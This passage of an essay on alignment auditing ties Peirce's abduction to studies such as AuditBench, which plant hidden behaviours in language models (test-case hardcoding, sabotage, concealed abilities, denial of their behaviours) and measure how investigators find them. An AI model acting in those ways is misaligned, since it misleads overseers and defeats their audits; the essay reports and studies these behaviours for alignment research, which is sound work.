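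This step fits the 1903 schema closely. Film recommendations in a weather report are surprising, but if the model had learned to add whatever a reward model favors, they would be a matter of course. Each addition on its own had a simpler explanation. The reference to Jane Austen, for example, might only have meant that the model had seen a lot of fiction in training. The investigator needed a common cause because the additions were so different, and it already had the idea of a reward model from its instructions.

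The investigator then asked about cooking, and the model suggested putting chocolate in chili. Asked how to spell "cat", the model mentioned two films about animals. These further oddities fit both the investigator's hypothesis and a simpler one, that the model had a collection of odd habits with no aim behind them. A better test would be to tell the model about a reward-model bias that was new to it. The model should start exploiting the bias if it pursued high scores, but carry on as before if it only had fixed habits. Sheshadri and colleagues included such a test in their replication.

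The investigator searched the training data instead. At turn 126 it found the invented research, including a study supposedly done at Oxford, and it soon decided that training on fictional research was the real cause. Later it noticed the same habits in conversations about beekeeping, sewing and coin collecting, topics it thought no research on reward models would cover. It concluded with 95 percent confidence that the root cause was "extensive coordinated fabricated content" in many fields. Its final report lists 139 behaviors, including a preference for long answers, but never identifies high reward-model scores as the model's aim.

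The investigator had treated two explanations as rivals when they were compatible, like the storm and the power cut. The invented documents help explain how the model came to have its objective. The beekeeping conversations didn't count against the turn 31 hypothesis either, because a model that adds whatever reward models score highly would presumably do so when the subject is bees. The investigator came close to the right candidate goal early in the 780-turn audit and then abandoned it.

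### Fifty-six models and ten guesses

Auditing a single model cannot show which sources of candidate goals work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues made 56 models for AuditBench by planting each of 14 behaviors in four ways. One behavior is praising the work of Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally, and another is subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. Many of the 14 are more like habits than goals, but a few come close to goals, such as steering conversations so that the user becomes emotionally attached.

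Each behavior was planted either with documents that describe it or with conversations that demonstrate it. The models were then trained not to admit the behavior, with either a milder or a stronger method.

In AuditBench, the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the audited model and usually had one additional tool. It submitted ten predictions at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behavior. Because the investigator did not have to rank the correct prediction first or endorse it, AuditBench is an unusually direct test of forming hypotheses.

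These are some of the average success rates over 16 runs on each model:

| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues a piece of raw text; a helper program writes the texts | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages; a helper sets up the conversations | 53.2% |
| The model continues an answer already begun; a helper writes the beginnings | 51.6% |
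| Any one of these three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper, a language model, wrote up to a hundred varied prompts at a time and returned everything the audited model produced. This gave the investigator many more chances to see something odd, and the helper did not have to guess the hidden behavior. For example, when models that favor Anthropic's researchers wrote the user's messages, they often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the models treated people from different companies. With the milder training against admissions, it found the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. It rarely found the favoritism without the tool.

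An auditor can also learn about training data indirectly, from what a model writes. The tool for continuing raw text succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned their behavior from documents. It helped much less with models trained on demonstrations, and hardly at all if those models had also received the stronger training not to admit the behavior. For those models, no tool tested improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

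### Evidence without a hypothesis

Some failures in AuditBench had little to do with forming hypotheses. When the investigator had a tool for making the model continue raw text but had no helper, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of its runs. In other cases it had strong evidence but still did not think of the right explanation.

One planted behavior was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected answers only for the known test cases. A tool that labels patterns in a model's internal activity identified the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was the right area, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating.

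Another model became peppier as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described its rising enthusiasm directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter and agree with users. Sycophancy is a well-known fault, so it probably came to mind easily. The right hypothesis differs from it only in that the enthusiasm grows, a detail the summaries had included.

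Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to generate the right hypothesis among many possibilities. Their other measurements fit this conclusion. They told a second language model what the planted behavior was and asked it whether each piece of a tool's output was evidence for that behavior. This question is much easier than the investigator's, and it lets them distinguish a tool that finds nothing from an investigator that doesn't understand what the tool found.

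These cases don't establish a permanent limit. Haiku 4.5 was already a modest model when they used it, and they expect better investigators to need less help. Still, the failures are a reason not to assume that more evidence alone will produce the right candidate goal.

### Candidates from inside the model

An auditor can also look for candidates in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow subject. They gave both versions 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and averaged the differences in activations over the first five words or word parts. They then translated these averages into words, and added them to the trained model's activations to exaggerate what the training had changed.

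The results were often easy to interpret. A model that had picked up a love of cats from training on lists of numbers yielded words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers exaggerated the change, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by mentioning a "cozy cat coffee". An AI investigator with these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as one that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

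These clues already contain much of the hypothesis. Someone who sees "cat" and "kitty" hardly has to invent the idea that training gave the model an interest in cats. But the method requires a copy of the model from before the training in question. It also reveals a subject more readily than an aim. The words "stocks", "high" and "investing" could come from a model that recommends risky investments or from one that warns against them, and the auditor has to question the model to find out which.

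In AuditBench, the investigator using plain chat found one model's hidden skepticism toward AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With labels for the model's internal patterns, it succeeded in 8 runs, because labels about regulation and criticism of government gave it ideas for what to ask. Other tools did better on this model, including one that described the activations in ordinary sentences, with which the investigator succeeded in 14 runs.

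Internal evidence might also show that a model's scattered oddities are related. In their replication of Marks and colleagues' model, Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature that became active when the model recommended a film, urged people to vote, quoted a country's population or added a needless decimal point. The feature was also active on the invented documents about reward models. An auditor who found it would have good reason to look for a single cause. However, Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the 52 biases when they interpreted the feature, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't know them.

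### Asking the model

The most direct way to get a candidate goal would be to ask the model what its goal is. Li, Phuong and Tan tried to make such answers more honest in *Spilling the Beans* (November 2025). They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. None of the exchanges mentioned hidden objectives.

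They then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective. In one, they told it to book travel for conference visitors using only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more, and to keep this restriction secret. Before the honesty training, the model always denied having a hidden objective. Afterwards it admitted to one almost every time it had one, with false admissions in at most 1 percent of cases. Its answers to follow-up questions revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the objective's details, depending on the task.

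But these objectives were in the model's written instructions, so it only had to disclose something it could read. The method shows that training can make a model more willing to disclose what it has been told to do, but not that a model can describe a goal it acquired through training and has never seen in words.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted a known behavior in each of hundreds of versions of one model, then trained a small add-on that made these versions describe their own behavior. They then attached the add-on to models not used in its training. On AuditBench, an investigator with this tool succeeded in 59 percent of runs, six points more than with the next-best tool in their comparison. The advantage may be smaller, since the AuditBench paper reports 58.0 percent for its own best tool.

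With the add-on, the replicated reward-model exploiter also reported 16 of its 52 behaviors in answer to a hundred general questions, compared with only 2 without it. Yet its answers never mentioned the aim of getting high reward-model scores, perhaps partly because Shenoy and colleagues had trained the add-on to report one behavior per model. An auditor with these reports would still have to think of one aim that would make all the behaviors expected, as the AI investigator did at turn 31.

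Self-reports also need checking. With the add-on, two models that concealed their abilities reported some form of concealed ability in 33.0 percent of answers, but models that concealed no abilities did so in 15.8 percent. Such a report is therefore a reason to test a model's abilities, but on its own it is weak evidence that the model is hiding them.

### What the auditor already expected

Auditors also bring candidate goals with them. Petri's standard instructions mostly set up dramatic situations in which a model could commit sabotage, and this focus influenced the AuditBench investigator that read Petri's summaries. The investigator questioned the models roughly one-third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of these runs, it asked questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise. In 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, it recognized models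 that defer to users who are wrong, but its successes with a model's hidden concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37.

A correct expectation is very useful. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested Anthropic's own audits on five versions of Claude, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations with each model. Samuel Bowman then had two hours to classify the models without knowing which were which, and he got all five right.

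The automated auditor's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on single conversations usually flagged sabotage by the other two, but the evidence was lost among many lesser faults in the summaries. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations that scored highest for worrying behavior. A score for bizarre behavior also helped.

Bowman already had sabotage as a hypothesis from the rules of the game. His task was closer to choosing between two given explanations of Carl's shopping trip than to the task in AuditBench. His audit shows that an auditor who knows what to suspect can find rare evidence quickly, but not whether Bowman would have thought of sabotage if nobody had mentioned it.

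### Peirce's readings and the auditors' work

The auditing researchers don't describe their work in terms of Peirce's abduction, so any claims here about what each reading could contribute to an audit are inferences from their results. The researchers might not accept them.

The generative reading describes the hardest part of AuditBench well. On this reading, an auditor looks for a surprising fact and for something that would make it expected. The investigator that learned about programming formats had a surprising fact but never found what would make it expected. The reading includes no procedure for finding this, so it would not have helped the investigator get from programming formats to faked test results. The useful methods, which did not come from this reading, were collecting varied answers, comparing a model with its earlier version, asking the model about itself, and pooling separate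 investigations.

Surprise is also a less reliable starting point than Peirce's schema suggests, because it depends on what the auditor considers normal. The rising enthusiasm in AuditBench was visible, but an investigator used to cheerful chatbots had little reason to find it strange.

The pursuit reading applies once an auditor has several candidates and limited time. Bowman could not have read thousands of conversations in two hours, so reading the most suspicious ones first was essential. The AuditBench investigator also had a fixed budget, and it often wasted questions on self-preservation. Peirce's advice to consider the resources a test requires would help in both cases, though it matters less when a test is one short question to a model. No ordering of the candidates could have helped the investigator that mistook rising enthusiasm for sycophancy, because the right hypothesis was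 not among them.

An audit usually has to end in a judgment as well. Bowman put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company above 97 percent and said he would try hard to block its wide release. Knowing which hypothesis to test first would not have justified that judgment. Inference to the best explanation (IBE) addresses what to conclude, and the beekeeping case shows why its conditions matter. Harman's rule would have required the investigator to reject the reward-model hypothesis before settling on another, and the investigator had no good reason to reject it. Peirce would have left the audit's final judgment to induction.

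### Goals that nobody planted

Researchers can score auditing games because they know the right answer, but this also limits what they can learn from the games about goals that arise by accident. Auditors of a model with a planted goal know there is something to find, whereas an ordinary model may have no hidden goal, or several vague tendencies that no single goal explains. An auditor who expects one root cause will probably propose one in either case.

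Somebody also had to think of each planted objective and express it in words or examples. In Marks and colleagues' model, the training data described the biases in plain English, so a search could find them. A goal that arose unplanned from reinforcement learning might not be described anywhere. These games also can't test whether an auditor could form a goal concept that nobody has yet, because the experimenters needed the concept to plant it.

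Planting an objective can leave traces in a model's activations. Minder and colleagues suspect that these are easy to read because narrow training makes the model overfit to the one idea that all its training examples share. Mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed the traces. They therefore warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models that acquired their behavior through broader training. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that such traces may make their own models easier to audit.

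Self-reports may carry over poorly too. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviors that were already in the original model when they trained their add-on. With the add-on, the model reported these behaviors in 8 and 10 percent of answers, compared with 22 and 26 percent when the same behaviors were planted afterwards. A goal from a model's main training would also be there before the add-on was trained. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) add in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a model that really underperforms on tests might not represent itself as doing so deliberately. Asking such a model about its intentions could fail even if it answered honestly.

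For these reasons, a failure in an auditing game is more informative than a success. An investigator that misses a behavior planted with thousands of clear examples will probably miss a subtler one that nobody intended. One that succeeds may have relied on traces of the planting. An auditor of an ordinary model has no known planted goal to compare with a candidate goal. The auditor can only test the candidate as the CoinRun researchers did with the moved coin and permeable wall, by finding a situation in which it predicts something its rivals don't and observing what the system does.
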